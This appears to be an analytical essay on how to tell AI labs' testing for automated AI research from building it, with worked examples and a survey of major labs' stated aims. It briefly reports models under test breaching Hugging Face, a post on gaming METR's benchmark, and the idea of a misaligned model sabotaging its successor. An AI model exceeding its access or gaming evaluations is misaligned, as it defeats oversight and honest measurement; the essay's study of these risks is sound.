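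One way to tell the two apart is to look at how people respond to a low score. An evaluator looking for danger can report it and stop, while a team with a target has to try again. Another is to check whether crossing a threshold changes the safeguards. If the lab only writes another document and releases the model on the same day with the same protections, the threshold has had little effect.

### 6. Does the work go on after the measurement, and at what cost?

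A test is finished once the evaluators know the answer precisely enough to make their decision, whereas building continues until the system is good enough, and often well beyond that.

The purpose of a lab's spending is a better guide than the amount alone. If computing power and staff go mainly into raising the score, the lab is building the capability. METR's human attempts at RE-Bench were part of testing, because they made its measurements easier to interpret and did not improve the agents. The amount is a poor guide because good tests can be expensive, and testing every new model will keep a team busy for years, while a small amount of extra training can be cheap.

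### The same 50 tasks, used twice

Suppose a lab has 50 research tasks, each with a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. One attempt takes an agent two hours on one GPU.

The safety team first uses the tasks to test a frozen model. It gives the model 20 attempts at each task, for a total of 1,000 attempts and 2,000 GPU-hours. The team then reports the average score, 0.4.

A second team then uses the same tasks as reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a task together with the software that lets a model act on it and scores what it does. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the training program compares each attempt's score *r* with the average for that task, *r̄*:

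advantage = *r* − *r̄*.

If the average on a task is 0.4, an attempt that scores 0.7 has an advantage of +0.3, and the program adjusts the weights to make the choices in that attempt more likely. An attempt that scores 0.2 has an advantage of −0.2, so its choices become less likely. The program repeats this for 100 rounds, which takes 80,000 attempts and 160,000 GPU-hours, 80 times as many as the test used.

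| Question | Testing a frozen model | Training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What is the stated aim? | To find out whether the model has reached the lab's threshold | To make the next model better at research |
| Do the results change the model? | No | Yes, after every round |
| Does the lab keep and use the output? | It keeps scores and transcripts as a record | The trained model becomes the lab's research agent |
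| Who commissions and owns the work? | The safety team | The team that trains agents |
| What does a higher score lead to? | Stronger security and a review before release | The team meets its target for the quarter |
| Does the work go on, and at what cost? | It stops after 2,000 GPU-hours and a month's work for two people | It takes 160,000 GPU-hours and eight people, who then write harder tasks |

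Someone who saw only the first round of training, before the program adjusted any weights, could not distinguish it from the test, because the model, tasks and scorers would be the same. So a screenshot of an agent doing research, or a list of its tasks, is little help in telling whether a project is building the capability or testing for it.

After the training, the lab can no longer use these 50 tasks as a fair test. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 might mean that the model has become a better researcher, or that it has learned tricks that work on these tasks. To tell which, the lab needs tasks the model hasn't trained on. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a real project of this kind, trained agents in automatically generated research environments and then scored them on two separate benchmarks, MLGym and MLAgentBench. The scoring was a test, but the project was building research agents. Its developers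 ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off computer environments that limit the damage an agent can do during the work but don't remove the ability it has gained.

The six answers shouldn't carry equal weight. Changing the model or using its output directly affects what AI systems can do, so a "yes" to either question normally outweighs a reassuring stated aim or funding from a safety team. If both answers are "no", the run itself was a test, and the remaining question is whether the lab ran it to guide a project to build the capability.

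### Extra training to bring out an ability

Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, is the main exception to the rule about changing the model. An evaluator may need it to elicit a capability the model already has. A model might be able to diagnose a failed training run but keep using the agent's tools wrongly, or refuse the task because its developers trained it to. A few hundred examples may be enough to fix either problem.

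In this case the weights do change, so the distinction depends on the other answers. A safety team that fine-tunes a copy, measures it, locks it away and stops there has run a test, but if the lab gives the copy to its research staff because it turned out to be useful, the lab has built the capability.

Even if the team deletes the copy, the training examples can survive, and another team can use them on the next model. It is also hard to say where eliciting an ability ends and building it begins, and we know of no agreed number of examples that marks the boundary. Five hundred examples of correct tool use probably bring out what is already there, while fifty thousand solved research problems probably teach the model something new. In the second case, the score describes the fine-tuned model better than the original, but it may still be relevant to a safety decision because it shows what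 somebody with the same data could train the model to do.

### A published benchmark that others train on

The same tasks can be used to test the capability or to build it, depending on who is using them, so it is best to ask about each user separately. For example, researchers who publish a benchmark may only be measuring the capability, but a company that then trains a model on that benchmark is building it.

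Benchmarks also differ in their publishers' stated aims. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published AI research, aims to calibrate expectations and prepare safeguards. Its developers warn that automated research could outpace people's ability to assess its implications. *FML-bench* (2026) compares research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and its developers say it can help others build more effective agents. On stated aims alone, *FML-bench* is closer to building the capability, though a company could probably train on either benchmark.

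Even a description of a test's tasks can be enough for a lab to train for it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives it as 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published short descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the suite that supplies most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours long. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, used those descriptions to work out what a lab should train on to raise its result, and recommended cybersecurity contests. The post counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, few enough for narrow training to make a visible difference.

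A lab is pursuing the capability only if it aims to build it or directly contributes to it. Publishing a benchmark does not by itself count, because the benchmark contributes only indirectly if someone else trains on it. The publisher is still partly responsible for effects it could foresee. As a compromise, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests sharing the full set privately with other labs, governments and outside evaluators, and publishing perhaps a small, partly random selection.

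### Everyday use of coding agents

Asking an agent to fix a bug in the training code counts as pursuit under the definition used here, because the lab keeps the fix and uses it to help make the next model. It counts even though the engineer who asks is not running a research programme, but one bug is a very small amount of pursuit.

For years, people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The difference now is how much they do this. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this speeds up its work.

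In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, from November 2026, Ball separates weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it plans and develops its successor autonomously. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as one thing. Early smiths using iron to make iron and engineers using software to write software are examples of weak recursion. Ball wants rules that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety work depends on it too.

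The distinction is useful, though Ball, who was writing in his own name, has an interest here as an OpenAI employee. Counting every coding assistant as pursuit would include every AI company and most software companies, which is true but not very informative. How much of the work the agents do and whether people still choose that work matter more. It also matters whether the lab trains models on records of its engineers' sessions. If it does, ordinary use has become a way of building a better research agent, even if no engineer involved thinks of it that way.

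### General coding gains

The hardest case is one where nobody has stated an aim of automating AI research and no team is responsible for it. A company trains its next model to be better at programming because customers will pay for that, and the model also turns out to be better at AI research. This is likely because much of AI research is software engineering, as Hyperdimensional argued in February.

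The six questions still help, but they need to be asked at each stage of the model's training and use. Training the model to program is general development. When the lab's researchers use it in their own work, the lab is using the capability. If the lab also adds research tasks to the training to improve the model further, it is building the capability. A spokesperson could truthfully say that no project at the company aims to automate AI research, even as its models get better at it every few months.

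A lab that aims at research ability could also get mostly high benchmark scores, even if another lab gets useful research ability by aiming at ordinary programming. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI systems might get better at AI R&D benchmarks without getting better at the broader tasks that have economic value.

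If labs can develop the capability without setting out to, asking them about their projects isn't enough. Somebody also has to test their general-purpose models, whatever the developers meant them for.

### Do the tests speed up what they measure?

Some people who work on AI safety think these tests make the problem worse. In *What's the deal with evals*, a forum comment, Quinn argues that evaluations have "steep capabilities externalities", meaning they speed up AI development as a side effect, because every new chart gives the labs another number to raise.

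*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argues at more length that METR's time-horizon curve could speed up AI even if no lab ever trained on METR's tasks. Its author once built a task for METR and is now less proud of having done so. The essay cites a January 2026 article in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia presented the curve as the one exponential to bet on. The essay also compares the curve to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies invested enough to keep up with it.

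The Sequoia article is good evidence that investors read the chart, but it doesn't show how much less they would have invested without it. A reader who replied to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that METR published the chart in March 2025, after the models that first formed the trend came out. So the chart can't have caused the trend, but it could have helped keep it going, which is closer to what the essay claims. The reader also said that scaling laws, which link a model's ability to its size, data and computing power, don't depend on anyone's will. That seems too strong, because people decide how much computing power to buy.

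Others defend the tests by arguing that they give labs little they don't already have. When Charlie Steiner asked on a forum, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one person suggested that the labs have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mostly helps everyone else see what is going on. Another recalled the argument that a benchmark may cover too little of a field to be much use for training. That argument looks weaker now. Fifty tasks make a poor training set, but they might serve as templates for thousands more, and *ML-AutoResearch* trained its agents in environments generated by a program.

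Paul Christiano, who helped to start METR when it was called ARC Evals, gave the fullest defence of sharing information about model capabilities in 2023. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he accepts that such information can speed up AI by attracting investment and giving researchers better ideas. But his "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harms, because developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. He also thinks that public tests are least informative to people already building AI as fast as they can, because those people know the models well.

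Part of Christiano's argument is about timing. He guesses that if work on AI agents speeds up progress by one day now, it slows later progress by about half a day, because someone has already made the easy improvements. He also guesses that a day of safety work when AI is very powerful is worth about two days of it now. The half day gained later is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 day now, which offsets the day lost. Christiano is open to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day for the later slowdown. At 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 there is a net gain equivalent to 0.8 of a day now.

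We shouldn't quote "5 to 10 times" as an estimate for today, because both the harms and the benefits have changed since 2023. When Christiano was writing, he thought people invested far less in agents than in larger models. He says in a footnote that speeding up a field with high investment probably loses further time later instead of recovering any. Labs now put great effort into agents, so by his reasoning, time lost by speeding them up today is less likely to be recovered. But one more benchmark may add very little speed to a field already moving this fast.

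The benefits of testing depend on who pays attention to the results. Open Philanthropy reports that UK and US government institutes used benchmarks it had funded when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and it wants harder ones. But Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, argued that tests of automated AI research worry only people who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Daniel Eth disagreed in a reply. If Ngo is right, a high score will alarm few people in government, and it may excite many investors.

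Tests of research ability are especially open to this criticism because many AI companies want a model that is better at AI research. Few want one that is better at designing biological weapons, so a test for that gives them little commercial reason to improve their scores. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* supports tests that push developers in a safer direction, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. It also concedes that governments seem to learn from the time-horizon chart. Nobody in this dispute has measured how much any test sped up AI, so both sides are guessing. For now, the case for keeping the tasks private seems stronger than the case for not testing.

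### The objection that nobody can observe intent

A critic might say that all this depends on what people at a lab intend, which outsiders can't know. People often have several intentions at once, and they can change their minds after the work is done.

Only the question about the stated aim is directly about intention. The others are about things that leave records. A training run produces new weights, computing power appears in a budget, and someone either merges the agent's code or doesn't. Pursuit also includes the direct effects of a lab's work, so a lab that trains a model on research tasks is pursuing the capability even if everyone involved sincerely thinks of it as a test.

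The critic is right in one case, when a lab has written the 50 tasks but hasn't run them yet. There is no changed model or output to examine, and the same tasks could serve either purpose. Only the lab's plans distinguish testing from building, and those plans may change, so nobody can tell yet which the lab is doing.

In practice, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than intent. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that useful evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. An outsider will often know a project's stated aim and perhaps which team did the work, but not what happened to the model's weights. The aim and the team are also the easiest details for a lab to arrange. A lab that wanted to look as if it were only testing could put its safety team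 in charge and call the project an evaluation. It would have more trouble hiding the use of 160,000 GPU-hours from someone with access to its records.

### RAND's scheme

In October 2026, the US research organisation RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that AI already automates significant parts of AI research and writes most of the new code at several frontier labs. They also find that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

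In their RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues seek much of the evidence needed to answer the six questions. They list three things that neither frontier labs nor the leading hardware companies report systematically. The first is the share of the work that AI has taken over, which would help with the case of everyday coding agents. The second is how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, which bears on the cost of a project. The third is how much of the improvement in models comes from AI systems' ideas, which would show whether a lab keeps and uses the output.

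RAND looks at how far AI contributes to its own improvement across the industry, while the six questions cover what one project is for and what it does. A lab full of coding agents would matter a great deal to RAND even if no team there had set out to automate research. Other schemes also focus on how much AI does. For example, the five-level scale that Live Science reports runs from development led mostly by people to systems that improve the way they improve themselves. Such a scale is useful for following a trend, but it can't show whether a lab is using 50 particular tasks for testing or for training.

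RAND also looks at who sets the agenda, which the six questions leave out. Ball raises much the same point in Hyperdimensional. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, and Ball asks who specifies those tasks. He suspects it is very often human researchers, following goals their managers set. Who sets the agenda would be a good seventh question for judging how close a lab is to full automation, but it is less useful for telling building from testing, because a person can choose every task even in a training run.

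Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside labs have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. This security risk comes from the agent's access, whatever the project is for. A safety team that runs an agent on the lab's real systems to see how well it does research is testing the capability by all six questions, but it still needs to protect those systems as carefully as a team building such an agent.

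## What the largest US companies are doing

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use AI systems to do part of the research behind their next models, so all three are pursuing automated AI research as well as testing for it. OpenAI has gone furthest in public by setting a target date for an automated AI researcher. Meta uses AI-written code in its own systems, and some of its researchers want to use AI to speed up AI research. There is too little evidence to judge xAI or Microsoft.

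Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own posts and interviews. It gives a fairly good picture of what executives say they are aiming for, but much less information about how well the systems work. Executives also rarely describe the training data, and such descriptions would help a great deal in telling building the capability from testing for it.

### OpenAI's goals

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two target dates for automating AI research. According to The Information, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said on a livestream that he expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On X, chief executive Sam Altman described the 2028 system as "a true automated AI researcher". He expected the intern-level system to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and warned that OpenAI might totally fail at the goal.

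The Information gave OpenAI's ambition to automate AI research as one reason for the company's heavy focus on coding, since a model that programs well can take over work such as running experiments. Research ability therefore seems to have been one of OpenAI's goals, not only a by-product of better coding for customers.

The goal sounded more modest by June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three main goals, but they now expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with its staff. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

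The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat from fully autonomous research. That is partly right, because a lab could hand a significant fraction of its research to AI by automating coding and monitoring, without having a system that can run a whole project. But Altman's October post had not promised full autonomy, and an automated researcher can still have a human supervisor. In September 2026, OpenAI returned to the stronger wording and reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

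OpenAI announced in the same September post that it had met the first goal. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI defines an intern loosely, as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, which is compatible with that definition.

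OpenAI's goal for 2028 is no easier to check. The company wants a system that works under human supervision to make progress on deep learning and alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a more demanding goal, a system that could set its own research questions. Unless OpenAI publishes a test beforehand, it could declare success in March 2028 with a system that falls well short of Kahn's description.

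### Whether OpenAI's statements fit together

OpenAI has repeatedly qualified these goals. On 6 September 2026, it wrote that the case for automated research did not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, posted on 21 September, it wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", a passage quoted in Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*. The OpenAI post also repeats the goal of building an automated AI researcher. In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI said that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

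Pachocki (2026) was blunter in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by working on it more, but considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. That trade-off is better evidence of the company's aim than a general mission statement.

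The statements are compatible if read literally. OpenAI plans for people to supervise the automated researcher, while in full RSI the systems would improve themselves without needing people. A company can build the supervised version and decide not to go further. In the November sentence, OpenAI tells readers how to interpret its reports but doesn't promise not to pursue full RSI. The statement of 21 September is closer to a commitment, but it depends on a judgement about when RSI is safe.

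In practice, the statements are harder to reconcile, because a supervised researcher would need most of the abilities that full RSI requires. Once a system can carry out whole projects, the lab may only have to stop requiring a person to approve each step to reach full RSI. OpenAI's denials are therefore more about how it intends to use the system than about what it is building. Its September post on research acceleration says that progress towards "aligned RSI" is important for its mission, but doesn't define "full RSI". It is unclear how OpenAI would recognise when aligned RSI had become full.

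Pachocki acknowledges some of this tension. He doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. He would rather keep people involved and coordinate to slow development when necessary. Still, his strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

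Kahn considers this circular, since Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more of it. The argument isn't strictly circular if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway. In that case, a lab that stopped would lose its chance to build defences and might not make anyone much safer. But every leading lab can say the same about its competitors and use the argument to justify speeding up, even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

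OpenAI slowed some of its work in 2026. In July, models it was testing breached Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, after early evidence of dangerous cyber abilities, it imposed further security restrictions on its Astra models. The GPU allocation for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased GPU use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

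### What OpenAI's agents have contributed

OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from, according to an account of the November report by the Argentine news site Infobae (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they identified, though AI models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

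Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea the researchers named. Some also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that people had to review closely before scaling it up. These accounts come from staff describing their own projects, and after a long conversation with an agent it is often hard to say who had an idea. Even so, agents have done more than write code for other people's ideas, because their suggestions have reached the design of a new model.

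By the six questions, OpenAI is both building and using the capability. It says publicly that it wants an automated researcher, its chief scientist directs research towards that goal, and agents' work goes into new models. OpenAI also tests for this capability as a danger, so progress towards its goal can also be a warning. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. That is close to the comparison OpenAI uses to define its High threshold for self-improvement.

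### Google DeepMind and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's best-known project of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025. A person gives AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the program. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new versions, then puts some of the best ones into later prompts for the models to build on. It can only work on problems where a computer can score the answer, which include many problems in AI engineering.

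One of those problems was a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in neural networks, into smaller pieces. This sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Amdahl's law shows why the second number is so much smaller. If *p* is the kernel's share of the original training time, and the kernel becomes 1.23 times as fast, then

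share of training time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01.

This gives a *p* of about 0.05, so even an instant kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. Google also said that AlphaEvolve cut such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This may matter more than the 1%, because few engineers are good at writing kernels.

Google presented AlphaEvolve as a general tool for designing algorithms, and also applied it to mathematics, chip design and data-centre scheduling. Its stated aim was therefore broader than automating AI research. But Google used the faster kernel to train Gemini, so this part of the project counts as pursuing automated AI research. It was only a weak form of recursive self-improvement, because cutting training time by 1% does little to make the next Gemini better at finding further savings.

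### What Google DeepMind's executives say

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, says agents now have a larger role in Google's research. *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (GoogleWatchBlog, 2026), a German blog's account of a video, reports that AI agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini. In some parts of the research, models test hypotheses, build and train experimental models, and evaluate the results. Google expects the agents' share of computing power to grow.

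Gemini also generates some of its own training data and explores possible solutions to find strategies that don't appear in human data. Kavukcuoglu stressed that Google still uses human data because it helps the models understand how people want to work. Google has no fully automatic process that produces the next Gemini.

Control over computing power matters because an engineer who asks an agent to run one experiment still decides what that experiment is worth. An agent with its own allocation can choose among experiments and abandon those that look unpromising, which is closer to what an automated researcher would do. The size of the allocation and who chooses the research question also matter. "An agent with its own allocation" could describe one with 1% of the GPUs and a narrow assignment or one with 30% and a broad goal.

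In a *Financial Times* interview published at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu attributed Google's faster model development and recent performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, Mint reported. He also said Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026) noted that the interview did not quantify the improvement.

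These comments are hard to reconcile with Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, the head of the lab credited self-improvement with speeding up development.

Both could be true. A modest acceleration might matter in a close race without being "significant" in a safety report, and Google's agents may have improved since the assessment. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean that AI helps to make AI. The size of the acceleration matters because one of Google's capability levels depends on whether its models have substantially accelerated AI progress. If the acceleration Kavukcuoglu described was large, it should appear in the next safety assessment, but if it was small, his explanation for Google's recent progress leaves out most of the causes.

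Google also has a commercial reason to make self-improvement sound important. In August 2026, The Information reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the AI industry's spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Google needs much of the same equipment to serve its customers, so this isn't a budget for automated research. But Alphabet can justify the spending to investors more easily if they believe AI will soon speed up its own development.

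Google DeepMind is also building and using the capability. The strongest evidence is that it gives agents computing power for Gemini research and plans to give them more. Its stated aim is less definite than OpenAI's. Kavukcuoglu still says DeepMind's guiding ambition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He describes self-improvement mainly as a way to develop models faster.

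### Anthropic

Anthropic has described in detail how much it relies on AI, but has been less direct about whether automated research is a goal. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. One engineer had not written any code for five months.

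That figure measures code rather than research, and Claude could write much of the routine code while making few of the important decisions. It does show that Anthropic keeps the code Claude writes. Claude is doing much of the programming at a company that mainly builds new versions of Claude, so Anthropic is using the capability even if it never set out to build an automated researcher.

Fortune (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote the company's June essay on RSI. The essay presents RSI as something the company's current trend could lead to, given enough computing power, rather than as a target, and says that it is "not inevitable". But Anthropic is partly responsible for that trend, because its staff decide how much development to delegate to Claude.

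Some outsiders doubt Anthropic's motives for these statements. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, Scientific American reported. The warnings can look to other sceptics like a business strategy that draws regulators' attention while Anthropic keeps developing AI quickly. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine that he expected AI to continue progressing, perhaps faster, but saw no cause for concern. These views are reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's predictions, but they give less reason to doubt its account of who writes its code, because customers and former employees could contradict that account if it were badly wrong.

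Anthropic's most explicit project is automated alignment research. In one experiment, a researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to explore in scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents developed techniques that beat a baseline designed by Anthropic. Clark describes the result in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, as a small proof of concept that had not yet carried over to a production model.

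That experiment was meant to make AI safer, but it was also an attempt to automate research. Anthropic could restrict the agents to safety projects, but the ability would be hard to restrict if the company later used the same model for other research.

By the six questions, Anthropic is clearly using the capability, and it is building at least some systems meant to do research. It is less clear from its public statements whether it specifically trains Claude to become an automated AI researcher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail about how AI tools speed up its work and what RSI might mean. The June essay began to do so. Details of which research tasks Anthropic uses in training would help answer the question about Claude's training more than another figure for the share of code written by AI.

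### Jack Clark's forecast

In a May 2026 newsletter essay, Clark put the chance of AI research happening without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a smaller model might train its own successor as a proof of concept within a year or two.

This was Clark's personal forecast, not an Anthropic target. He wrote that he based it mainly on public papers and products, and he called it a reluctant view because he wasn't sure society was ready for what would follow.

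Clark starts with programming. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Many jobs in AI research, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person a few hours, and Clark estimated that models could already handle tasks of that length. AI agents had also begun to supervise other agents, so that a group of them could divide up a larger project.

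Clark then looks at tasks closer to AI research. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In PostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve small open models through further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions of those models prepared by professional researchers.

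Clark's main argument is that most progress in AI research comes from scaling up a system, finding out what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again. Rare ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, can change the field, but most of the work is less inventive. If he is right, AI systems that never have a brilliant idea could still improve their successors, though more slowly than systems that do.

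The benchmarks support the engineering half of this argument better than the research half. Clark admits that each benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. That works for flaws that differ between benchmarks, but nearly all of these benchmarks share the bias towards well-defined tasks, so combining them doesn't remove it.

Clark wasn't sure how much of the research side AI could automate, and in May he didn't think it could yet invent radically new ideas. In OpenAI's November report, researchers credited Codex with insights that went into GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that agents are moving beyond routine work. But improving an idea in conversation with an expert is still far from independently choosing a new direction for the field.

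Clark also explains why small alignment failures could matter more in a recursive process. Suppose a technique preserves 99.9% of what its designers want each time one model builds the next. The share left after *n* generations is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. Real errors could be less harmful if people found them early, or more harmful if a misaligned model deliberately made the next one worse.

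### The six questions for the three leading labs

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the stated aim? | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AGI, with self-improvement as a way to develop models faster | Automated alignment research; no stated target date for RSI in its June essay |
| Do the results change the model, its data or its tools? | Yes, agents help to develop ideas and code for new models | Yes, Gemini generates some training data and AlphaEvolve improved a training kernel | Yes through Claude's code; less clear for training on research tasks |
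| Does the lab keep and use the output? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who leads the work? | The chief scientist and the research organisation | The lab's leadership and the teams developing Gemini | Engineers across the company, with researchers leading the alignment experiment |
| What does a higher ability lead to? | Progress towards a public goal, and possibly stronger safeguards | Faster model development, and possibly stronger safeguards | More delegation to Claude, and possibly an outside review |
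| Does the work go on, and at what cost? | Yes, with heavy daily use of agents | Yes, with a growing share of Gemini's computing power | Yes, with a growing share of AI development |

All three companies run capability evaluations as well, which the table leaves out.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The clearest statement of an aim at Meta comes from two researchers, Weston and Foerster. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue against making self-improving AI the main goal because it is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They prefer "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together, from coming up with ideas to running experiments.

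Weston and Foerster argue about how to automate AI research and don't reject doing so. They explicitly want to improve AI systems' ability to do research with people, partly to accelerate the field. By the first of the six questions, that is building the capability. Keeping people in the process could make it safer, though the skills that make an AI system a good research partner would also help it work alone. The paper sets out their own position and isn't a plan for the whole company.

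Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, although slowly. According to Clark's essay, Meta has used language models to write optimised kernels for its own infrastructure, in a programming language called Triton. If those kernels run the systems that Meta uses to train or serve its models, this is the same kind of work as Google's use of AlphaEvolve.

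So Meta uses AI for some AI engineering and employs researchers who want AI to do more. It is less clear how much Meta spends on this, or whether its main model developers have adopted co-improvement as a goal.

The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is mostly indirect. In August 2025, Musk announced Macrohard, a project to create a software company run entirely by AI. A system that could do all the work of a software company could probably do much of the engineering at an AI lab. But the announcement was about software in general, and it doesn't show whether xAI was training a system to do AI research or how much of xAI's own research AI does today.

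Microsoft has worked on both testing and building. Its 2025 framework for governing frontier models lists advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI R&D, among the capabilities Microsoft tracks as possible dangers. Microsoft researchers have also released RD-Agent, open-source software in which AI agents propose ideas for machine-learning projects, write the code, test it and use the results to choose what to try next. RD-Agent's stated aim makes it a building project, but its release doesn't establish whether the teams making Microsoft's own models rely on it.

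These examples are too few to rank xAI or Microsoft against the three leading labs. Either company could be doing much more internally than these examples show. Outsiders would learn more from records of how agents contributed to a particular model than from another general statement about superintelligence.

### Whether it is on every lab's roadmap

Dean Ball claimed in February 2026 that every frontier lab has self-building AI on its public roadmap. The claim fits OpenAI best, because OpenAI had already announced plans for an automated researcher and given a date. But Ball overstated those plans when he wrote in Hyperdimensional that OpenAI envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research interns within about nine months. Altman had written of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which could mean far fewer interns if each needed many GPUs.

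The claim is weaker for the other labs. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May that AI companies were openly trying to automate AI research. He cited Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, but for Google DeepMind he cited only a statement that people should automate alignment research when feasible. Given what he was arguing, he had good reason to cite a stronger statement if he knew of one.

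The timing also counts against Ball's account. The Information reported in August that researchers had been discussing recursive self-improvement (RSI) since at least early 2023, but that companies had begun talking about it publicly only in recent weeks. OpenAI's 2025 goal is an exception because it amounted to RSI, although Altman called it an automated AI researcher. Google's most direct statements came in August and November, after Ball's essay.

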